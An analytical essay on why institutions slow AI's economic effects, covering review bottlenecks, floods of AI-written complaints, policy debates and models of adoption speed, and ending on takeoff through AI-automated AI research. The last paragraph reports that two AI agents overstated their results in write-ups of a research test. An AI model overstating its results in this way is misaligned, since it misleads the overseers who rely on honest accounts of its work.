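The clearest bottleneck was human attention. The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by letting AI do much of the reviewing, and by the end AI reviewed 84 percent of pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

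The share of changes that developers later had to reverse didn't rise. So the company may have lost little by dropping some human reviews, although this measure misses defects that take years to cause trouble. Its experience isn't unusual, since most reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests because of AI, many of them low-effort submissions from newcomers.

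More code doesn't necessarily mean more software. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. When Amodei described enormous productivity gains at Anthropic, Patel asked him where the renaissance of software was. These findings help to answer that question.

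Both numbers could be true. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster while everything else takes the same time. The total time then falls by 23 percent, and a team can release 30 percent more software. Most of the remaining time goes on deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing with colleagues that it's ready.

Most of this comes from a shortage of human attention and from the ordinary work of coordination. It is institutional only in the broad sense that includes how a company organises itself. The weak growth in downloads suggests that users' attention is also limited, since they have only so many hours to try new programs. It could also mean that the additional programs weren't very good.

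### Scientists' growing backlogs

Researchers have a similar problem, but they can't solve it just by changing who reviews the work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

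Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as the earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The limit is mainly physical for a biologist waiting for cells to grow, and institutional for a psychologist who needs an ethics board's approval. For a theorist with forty promising ideas to read, it is a shortage of attention. A longer list of hypotheses may also contain more bad ones, in which case less science is being held up than the size of the backlog suggests.

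These limits differ in who can remove them. The software company needed nobody's permission to let AI review its code, and did so within months. An American hospital that wanted AI to clear low-risk mammograms on its own would first need Medicare to change its payment rule, however good the model was.

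## Can AI speed up the institutions themselves?

The staff of the agency that sets Medicare's payment rules read evidence, draft documents and answer public comments, and AI can do much of that work. If AI made agencies much faster, institutional limits would ease as models improved, even if no rules changed. But applicants, objectors and litigants can use the same models, which could give agencies more to process.

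How fast an agency can decide an application depends on what its staff do after receiving it. A planning application in England is a typical case.

| Step | Kind of work | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Reading | Most of it |
| Notify neighbours and wait for comments | Legal duty | Writing the notices, but not the wait of at least 21 days |
| Summarise comments and specialists' advice | Reading and drafting | Most of it |
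| Weigh the project against local policy | Judgement | Finding the relevant policies and past decisions |
| Agree on conditions and payments | Bargaining | Drafting the terms |
| Decide | Legal duty and politics | Very little |

Faster reading helps most where files sit unread because nobody has time for them. *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (Eichler, 2026) reports research by the union UNISON that found one in ten council planning posts in England were vacant. AI could do some of the missing planners' work.

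### Why knowing the answer is seldom enough

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped set up the US Digital Service, thinks American governments have lost state capacity, the ability to carry out their own policies, mainly by adding procedures and never removing any. New Jersey runs its unemployment insurance under 7,119 pages of active regulations, she said in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*. A programme like that can't easily expand in a crisis, when claims may rise ten- or twentyfold.

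Even sensible rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) gives the example of a federal security law under which software teams are supposed to choose the relevant safeguards from a list of about 300. In practice, they often have to implement all 300, because every layer of management must sign off and nobody above the team knows which ones matter. This can add months or years to a project, and it takes time away from testing, which would do more for security.

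Officials have good reasons to be this cautious. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies suffer more for permitting something that later causes harm than for delaying something useful. A smarter model doesn't change that incentive, and it may make matters worse if officials use it to write longer justifications for the same decision.

Pahlka thinks AI makes reform easier. Her interviewer, Jordan Schneider, estimates that mapping 7,119 pages by hand would take tens of thousands of hours. AI could do most of that work. But she says of an AI system, "It can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." Almost every bad procedure benefits somebody, such as a contractor whose business depends on it. Legislators also often agree on a programme's rules because they can't agree on its purpose, so simplifying the rules reopens the argument about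 its purpose.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published in October 2025, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama described an AI engineer's prediction that advanced AI would bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replied that engineers already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and shop owners don't want the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities, and in some cities armed gangs make money by reselling water. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he wrote, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

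That argument is convincing about the gangs but too strong about the rest. If AI made the pipes and the planning cheaper, bills would rise less and fewer residents would object. Better scheduling could cut each street closure from a month to a week. Better technology can therefore reduce some political conflicts, although someone still has to settle those that remain.

### What agencies have got from AI so far

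British councils hold many old planning records on paper or as scanned maps. In 2025 the British government reported that Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini model, turned a record into usable data in three minutes, at least twenty times faster than the one to two hours it takes by hand. But digitising old records is background work, so individual planning decisions don't speed up by the same factor.

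Another government tool, Consult, sorts replies to public consultations by theme. It sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The figures for these tools come from the government, which built them. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the government introduced two more in June to speed up the processing of planning applications.

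Evidence from US federal environmental review is thinner. The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built AI tools that search past reviews and sort public comments. In 2024 its researchers tested language models on questions about environmental impact statements, and the models did better on closed questions than on problem-solving ones. Today's models are much stronger, but this kind of test can't show whether any review finished sooner. Some of the time a review takes is also physically limited, because it goes on fieldwork such as counting birds in the breeding season.

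The best-measured success is in permitting home solar systems, and it needed no language model. California requires most cities and counties to approve simple systems automatically online if they meet the code. Symbium, a company, has encoded local rules so that software can check an application against them (Chaudhri et al.). SolarAPP+, a similar tool developed by a federal laboratory, got typical projects through permitting and inspection about 14 business days sooner. Ordinary software could do this because legislators had already decided that a compliant system deserves a permit, so officials didn't need to use their judgment.

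AI is well suited to searching for obsolete rules. San Francisco's city attorney worked with Stanford researchers who used AI to find every report that the city's laws require, about 500. He proposed dropping, merging or changing more than a third of them, including one about newspaper racks that no longer existed. The search was quick, but the Board of Supervisors had to vote on the changes.

Federal rules are harder to remove. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI tool to review more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, though an employee said the tool had misread the law several times. To repeal a rule, an agency usually has to give notice and invite comments, as it does for a new one. Pahlka cites a government estimate that this process takes four years on average, whereas a faster AI review could have saved at most another two weeks.

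Chaudhri and colleagues cite an estimate that accumulated federal regulation has cut US growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980, which is more than Cowen expects AI to add. If that estimate is right, the potential gains are large. But it leaves out the benefits of regulation, such as cleaner air, and Patrick McLaughlin, one of Chaudhri's colleagues on the paper, co-wrote it. The paper also warns that automating compliance can entrench a bad rule, because fewer people then feel the burden of keeping it.

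Governments have also been slow to adopt AI. According to Big Think, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, guessed at a conference in October 2025 that just under 10 percent of government workers used AI. A Gallup survey put the figure for American workers at 40 percent. A guess and a survey are hard to compare, and both are more than a year old. Pahlka blames procurement rules, legal reviews and contracts that still pay for programmers' time even though AI has made software cheaper. She also criticises a New York law that stops agencies from changing a public servant's job because of AI.

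### Cheaper objections and lawsuits

Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments limit demand by making procedures hard to use, often deliberately, and that AI removes this difficulty. In Britain, the number of people bringing claims to employment tribunals rose by 39 percent in the year to March 2026, and some hearings are now scheduled for 2029.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. These include surges in comments on local development plans in Britain and on environmental reviews in Germany. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. In nearly every case, people used a chatbot to write the text and did the rest themselves, so agents that can also fill in the forms may cause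 larger surges.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these surges. From 2,288 services, they kept only those where somebody had already blamed AI. Overloaded officials may find AI a convenient excuse, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released.

American court records are better evidence. From 2005 to 2022, the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. By 2025 it was almost 17 percent, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Since 2019, self-represented cases have risen by 62 percent, while cases with lawyers on both sides have fallen by 3 percent. The increase was largest in suits that need a lot of drafting, as one would expect if AI were responsible. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise for plaintiffs alone, which persisted after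 accounting for earlier trends.

Many of these people may have good claims and no money for a lawyer, so the surge is partly a gain in access to justice. But a judge has to read a well-formatted complaint whether or not the claim has merit.

Writing an effective planning objection used to take days and some knowledge of the law. Objector, a British service launched in 2025, offers to find grounds for opposing an application and write the letter for £45. Complaints to councils, including some about planning, are also getting longer. A group representing local government lawyers says most are now about ten times as long as they used to be, and one ran to about 200 pages (凤凰网, *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a Guardian report). Some letters cite foreign cases that have no force in Britain, but staff still have to check whether the writer has a real grievance.

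The number of letters alone doesn't decide a planning application. Officials can group a thousand identical letters and answer them once, but AI makes it easy to write a thousand different ones. This matters a great deal in the United States, because a court can send a decision back to an agency that ignored a significant comment.

Suppose an office receives 100 applications a week and decides all of them. AI then lets its staff decide 130 a week, but applications rise by 55 percent, as in the German courts, to 155. The backlog grows by 25 a week and reaches 1,300 after a year. That is ten weeks' work even at the faster pace, so applicants wait longer than they did before the office used AI.

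### How theoretical computer scientists responded

Academic conferences have the same problem, but they can change their rules faster than a government. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. STOC adopted new rules, but the public list still showed 1,665 papers.

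The committee worried that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, so they can't explain the result or answer questions about it. Each author may now submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Writing a long proof used to show that the author had taken the time to understand it, and the video is meant to show this instead.

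The committee has 99 members, so 1,665 papers come to about 17 per member, or about 50 if three members read each paper. AI has recently proved major results in this field, so not all the submissions are junk, and reviewers can't safely throw out papers that look machine-made. Submissions have grown even faster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, where they tripled in a year to 60,000. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major AI conference.

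Governments can ration too, with fees, word limits or a requirement to appear in person. Such measures are much quicker to introduce than extra capacity, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to stop most floods. But a fee that deters frivolous claims also deters poor people with good ones. Governments also have less freedom to turn people away than conferences, which can tell an author to come back next year. A court generally can't refuse a citizen who has a right to sue.

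### Could AI agents strike the bargain instead?

Some optimists hope that AI will let people settle disputes without going through an agency. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. Economists call this the Coase theorem.

Suppose a housing project would earn a developer $3 million and cost 1,000 neighbours $1,000 each in noise and lost views, or $1 million in total. If the neighbours have the right to block it, the developer can pay each of them $2,000 and still make $1 million. If the developer has the right to build, the neighbours won't pay the $3 million it would take to stop the project, because it costs them only $1 million. The homes are built in both cases, and the law determines only whether the neighbours are compensated.

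Coase knew that bargaining is expensive. If each agreement takes $3,000 worth of meetings and legal work, 1,000 agreements cost $3 million, which wipes out the project's profit. So communities rely on zoning and public hearings, which are crude but cheaper. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI agents could make bargaining affordable. Each resident's agent would negotiate with the developer's agent based on what that resident cares about. At $10 per agreement, the total cost would fall to $10,000.

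Cheap negotiation doesn't solve the problem of holdouts. If every neighbour has a veto, each can refuse until the end and demand a large part of the profit. Just 300 neighbours demanding $10,000 each would use up the whole $3 million. An agent told to get the best price for its owner might well recommend holding out.

The difficulty remains even when talking takes no time or effort. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation private, no voluntary system of bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone in a group must agree, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can fall towards zero as the group grows. A majority vote stops holdouts from blocking a project, but the community then needs an institution to run the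 vote and make the losers accept the result.

Many neighbours would also distrust the offer. A promise to keep a data centre quiet means little unless somebody enforces it for twenty years, and residents who learned of a project only after officials had signed non-disclosure agreements have little reason to believe the developer. Offering money can also offend people. In 1993 researchers asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, and just over half said yes. When the researchers added compensation, support fell to about a quarter.

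The theorem also assumes that everyone knows who owns what. Residents can comment on a project, sue over it and vote against the councillors who approved it, but they don't own a sellable right to an unchanged view, and it is a crime for a councillor to sell a vote. It is often unclear who counts as a neighbour, since a data centre may raise electricity bills a hundred miles away. Somebody has to define these rights before agents can trade them, and the people who would lose from the definition will fight it.

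Bargaining by AI agents looks much more promising where there are few parties and their rights are clear. The contracts that hospitals negotiate one at a time before a drug trial are good candidates, because both sides usually want the trial to go ahead and mostly need to agree on the wording.

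## Would the size of the gains force the barriers down?

A legislature can remove most institutional barriers, and it should have more reason to do so as AI becomes more valuable. In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who helped run Epoch AI, debated whether that incentive would be enough to let AI transform the economy.

Clancy and Besiroglu asked what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. They called growth explosive if it was at least ten times as fast as over the past century and stayed that fast for at least a decade. For US income per person, that means growth of 20 percent or more a year, or about ninety years of ordinary growth in ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

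### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI as it took over more work. Many of these are institutional. American car makers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Others have nothing to do with rules. Crops take a season to grow, audiences like live performers, and a robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as a human apprentice if nobody has recorded how the work is done. In contests such as advertising and patent fights, each side's AI may cancel out the other's.

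He didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thought that together they probably would. That conclusion depends on whether the obstacles are removed independently. Suppose growth takes off only after twenty obstacles are removed, and each has a 90 percent chance of being removed within a decade. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all twenty are removed is only 12 percent. If one government would remove either all twenty or none, the chance is still 90 percent.

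Besiroglu in effect argued that a single cause, the size of the gains, would remove most of the barriers. AI could raise output many times over, which would create "powerful incentives for eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". He thought companies would also get round slow experiments, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Rules against AI itself would become harder to enforce, because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. He also raised the possibility that, if AI made most human labour worthless, workers would lose political power and the people who profited from AI could shape the rules.

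Clancy objected that these arguments assume AI is already very powerful. If bottlenecks keep its effects small, nobody gains enough from it to change politics. For example, as long as Medicare won't pay for scans that AI reads alone, no American clinic can show how much money AI reading would save. The objection is good, but it is weaker when one state or country removes a barrier first and others can see the results.

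Falling training costs also do little to lower the older barriers on Clancy's list, since a builder with a cheap model still needs planning permission. Besiroglu ended the debate less confident than he began it, saying that any probability between 25 and 75 percent would fit the conflicting evidence.

### Weapons or power stations?

Erdil and Besiroglu listed three ways governments could slow AI: restricting large training runs, banning AI from certain kinds of work, and using copyright law to keep data away from developers. They thought such rules were unlikely to block explosive growth. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

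Erdil and Besiroglu compared AI with nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, because a country that gives up nuclear weapons while its rival builds them may lose a war, and not just a source of electricity. They expected AI to bring both enormous wealth and a military advantage, so they thought countries would only partly comply with any agreement to hold it back, as they have with arms control.

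Arms control has arguably worked better than this comparison suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, though only nine have them today. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to become much harder to monitor, because better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. The human brain uses very little energy and learns from far less data than today's models, so they saw no reason in principle why the resources needed for training should stop falling before they matched the brain's.

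The bigger weakness is that rivalry doesn't put pressure on every barrier. China might well overtake the United States if the United States limited the training of advanced models, but it gains almost nothing if American rules keep requiring a doctor to read every mammogram, even though American patients pay more. So a government that fears losing a race will help data centres and chip factories long before it challenges the medical profession. Nuclear technology is itself an example, because the United States kept thousands of warheads during the decades when it almost stopped building reactors.

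### Why costly rules survive

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often defeat much larger ones in politics. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million households $20 a year and earns each of 50,000 professionals an extra $30,000. The households lose $2 billion and the professionals gain $1.5 billion, so the country would be $500 million a year richer without the rule. But hardly anyone will spend a day lobbying to save $20, whereas the professionals will fund a permanent campaign.

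If AI could do the professionals' work for almost nothing, the rule might cost each household $500 a year instead of $20. Many more people would want to abolish it, as Besiroglu's argument requires. But the professionals would also fight harder to keep it, because it would protect all of their income instead of part of it.

Reform can fail even when most people would gain from it. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that this can happen if people don't know whether they will gain. Imagine 100 voters, 40 of whom know that a reform will make them $1,000 richer. Of the other 60, 20 will gain $1,000 and 40 will lose $1,000, but nobody knows which. Each of these 60 expects to lose $333 on average, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 people would have gained. If it had passed, the 60 who gained would have voted to keep it.

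Many workers are in this position with AI. An accountant can't easily tell whether it will make her more productive or replace her, so she has reason to support rules that keep it out. The example also suggests that temporary trials could matter a lot, because they show people whether they would gain.

Housing is the clearest case of a costly barrier that has lasted. In 2021, Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated how much land-use rules add to American land prices by comparing what developers paid for land they could build homes on with what homeowners paid for a little extra garden. The difference is roughly the value of permission to build, which was about $400,000 per quarter acre in the San Francisco area.

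That is a huge reward for loosening the rules, and it has existed for decades because prices have been high. But existing homeowners benefit from scarcity and vote in local elections, while the people who would move into new homes often live elsewhere and can't vote there. California did exempt most new housing inside its cities from state environmental review in June 2025, but that was 55 years after it passed the law behind those reviews.

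Taxis are a good counterexample. In the early 2010s, a permit to run a yellow cab in New York sold for more than $1 million because the city limited the number of permits. Uber started offering rides without these permits, and its customers soon became a political force. In 2015 the mayor dropped a plan to limit the company's growth after it rallied its riders against him. The city imposed a limit in 2018, but by then the permits had lost most of their value.

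Uber won because people could try the service before officials decided whether to allow it. AI advice spreads the same way, since anyone can ask a chatbot a legal or medical question. Housing has no equivalent of Uber's riders, because nobody can move into an apartment building that the city never let a developer build.

### Looser and tighter rules in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has cited rivalry with China as a reason to remove obstacles to AI. It called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and promised faster permits for data centres. In September 2026, six large companies agreed with the White House on independent audits and stronger internal controls, but the country would keep relying on self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)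 calls the accord nonbinding. The companies have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Some states have created zones with lighter rules. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system can renew routine prescriptions by itself, once doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Trials like this could weaken Clancy's objection, because other states can see whether patients save money or come to harm.

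Attempts to stop states from writing stricter rules have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

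As of December, none of the three main bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
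|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

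The approval system in the MONITOR Act would be a smaller change than it sounds. In July the White House was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, though Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether it was really voluntary. Hashim and his co-authors say the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

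None of these bills is law, and slow institutions delay new restrictions as well as the removal of old ones. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Only one Republican backs the act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus in September, and Trump still opposed regulation.

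Other proposals would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers under California's unfair business practices laws and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal (2026), *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for agreement within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera (2026), *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*), though he has no power to impose one.

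China's proposed export controls fit the rivalry argument better than a general move towards caution. The October draft would restrict the export of 23 AI technologies but not their use within China. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Britain's old ban on exporting textile machinery had a similar purpose.

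Besiroglu expected the people who profit from AI to shape its regulation, and they are trying to, though not all of them ask for freedom from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and proposes principles for legislation. But according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a draft bill his company had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

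These two years are a weak test of Besiroglu's prediction, because AI's economic gains are still too small to overcome opposition. But they count against the simplest version, in which resistance steadily falls as AI becomes more capable. Models improved enormously, yet demands for new restrictions grew, because more capable AI makes people more afraid as well as richer. Nearly all the new proposals concern advanced models themselves. Rivalry with China has done little to change the licences, payment rules and planning laws that Clancy had in mind, apart from a few trials like Utah's.

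### When is it better to wait?

Slow adoption can have benefits if a technology might do lasting harm, although the debate so far treats barriers as a drawback. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be dangerous.

In the model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, meaning it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. If this happens, some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

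A sector should switch when the extra output is worth more than the risk of getting stuck. In the simplest version, where both technologies suit every sector equally well, this means

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which those technologies improve. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value later output. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket adds up everything the sector would lose from then on, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of its output.

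Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. They assume a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with the technology and damages of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, it is best to take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, it is best to take almost 60 years.

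The safest sectors should adopt a better technology sooner. By the formula above, they should switch after about 9 years in the faster case and 18 in the slower one. The most dangerous sectors should wait longer when the technology is more capable, because misuse then does more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters little compared with a permanent loss.

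The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example. At that rate, a loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year for ever is worth about 71 times its first year's value, but one that grows by 3.8 percent is worth 500 times. If growth exceeded 4 percent, the sums would become infinite, so the model can't be applied to Besiroglu's 20 percent. The result also reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, because faster improvement then means society should adopt the technology sooner.

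In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to let safe sectors adopt AI first, hold back those where the harm could be greatest, and relax the limits as evidence comes in. Today's barriers don follow that order, so the model doesn't justify them. Zoning slows down an architect who uses AI to design flats, but a social media company needs no permit to fill its site with AI-generated posts. Acemoglu and Lensman give disinformation as an example of something that could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Because companies bear only part of the damage they cause, they generally adopt too fast when nobody regulates them.

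### A limit that moves with the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however many sectors use the technology. In practice, people also learn from using it. A hospital that tries an AI system on 500 patients learns things that waiting would not reveal, though some side effects still take years to appear.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back, and a regulator wants to protect everyone else. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or stand to gain too much from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes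 as evidence arrives.

For example, a regulator might let an AI system prescribe to 10,000 patients in its first year and, if nothing goes wrong, to 100,000 in its second. The company is free to expand more slowly. If it does, it probably has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and in the model its caution also benefits the public. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast, which it can do without knowing what the company knows.

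Speed limits also have an advantage over other policies that give the same guarantee, because the regulator never has a reason to abandon them halfway. A company can't get better terms by rushing ahead or stalling. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly can allow time to make a technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws, and that their result still holds in that case.

They don't think AI should already have slowed down. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems premature, because people have since learned a great deal from larger models without significant harm. The SAFE AI Act includes a measure close to their proposal, which would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow.

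Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. Their model also has only one company and one regulator, so it doesn't cover what a government should do when a rival country refuses to slow down.

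## What does it imply for the speed of takeoff?

A takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or when its effects on the world accelerate sharply. AI companies could use AI to improve their own software faster, chip makers and power companies could expand production faster, and growth could speed up across the whole economy. These accelerations depend on the outside world to very different degrees. A legal speed limit would slow takeoff on purpose, whereas older permits and licences slow only some parts of it.

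| What accelerates | What it needs from outside | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, inside a laboratory | Training data and the computing power the company already has | Almost none |
| Production of chips and power | Land, minerals, factory equipment, skilled workers | Zoning, air permits, grid connections, trade licences |
| The whole economy | Willing customers, retrained workers, reorganised firms | Nearly every institution, from planning offices to medical insurers |

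Institutional limits therefore affect the order and spacing of the accelerations more than whether they happen. A laboratory could have far better software years before the grid can supply many more data centres, while hospitals and builders still work much as they do today.

### Research inside the laboratory

A company that trains a better model can use it to help develop the next one almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with hardware, which usually improves only after years of manufacturing and construction. The paper, whose co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

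No outside body had to approve that change. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside these companies or don't specify what to report. An approval rule that applied only to releases would leave a company free to use an unreleased model to build its successor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the software acceleration has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the study and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to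 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up AI caused.

OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration, but its cause is less clear. In November the company published figures for the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training, of 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

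AI assistance may explain some of this, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so its 2026 models could have benefited all at once from two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power. The earlier data support this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and noted the same gap.

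A laboratory can also speed up greatly while people still choose the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could manage without them. AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

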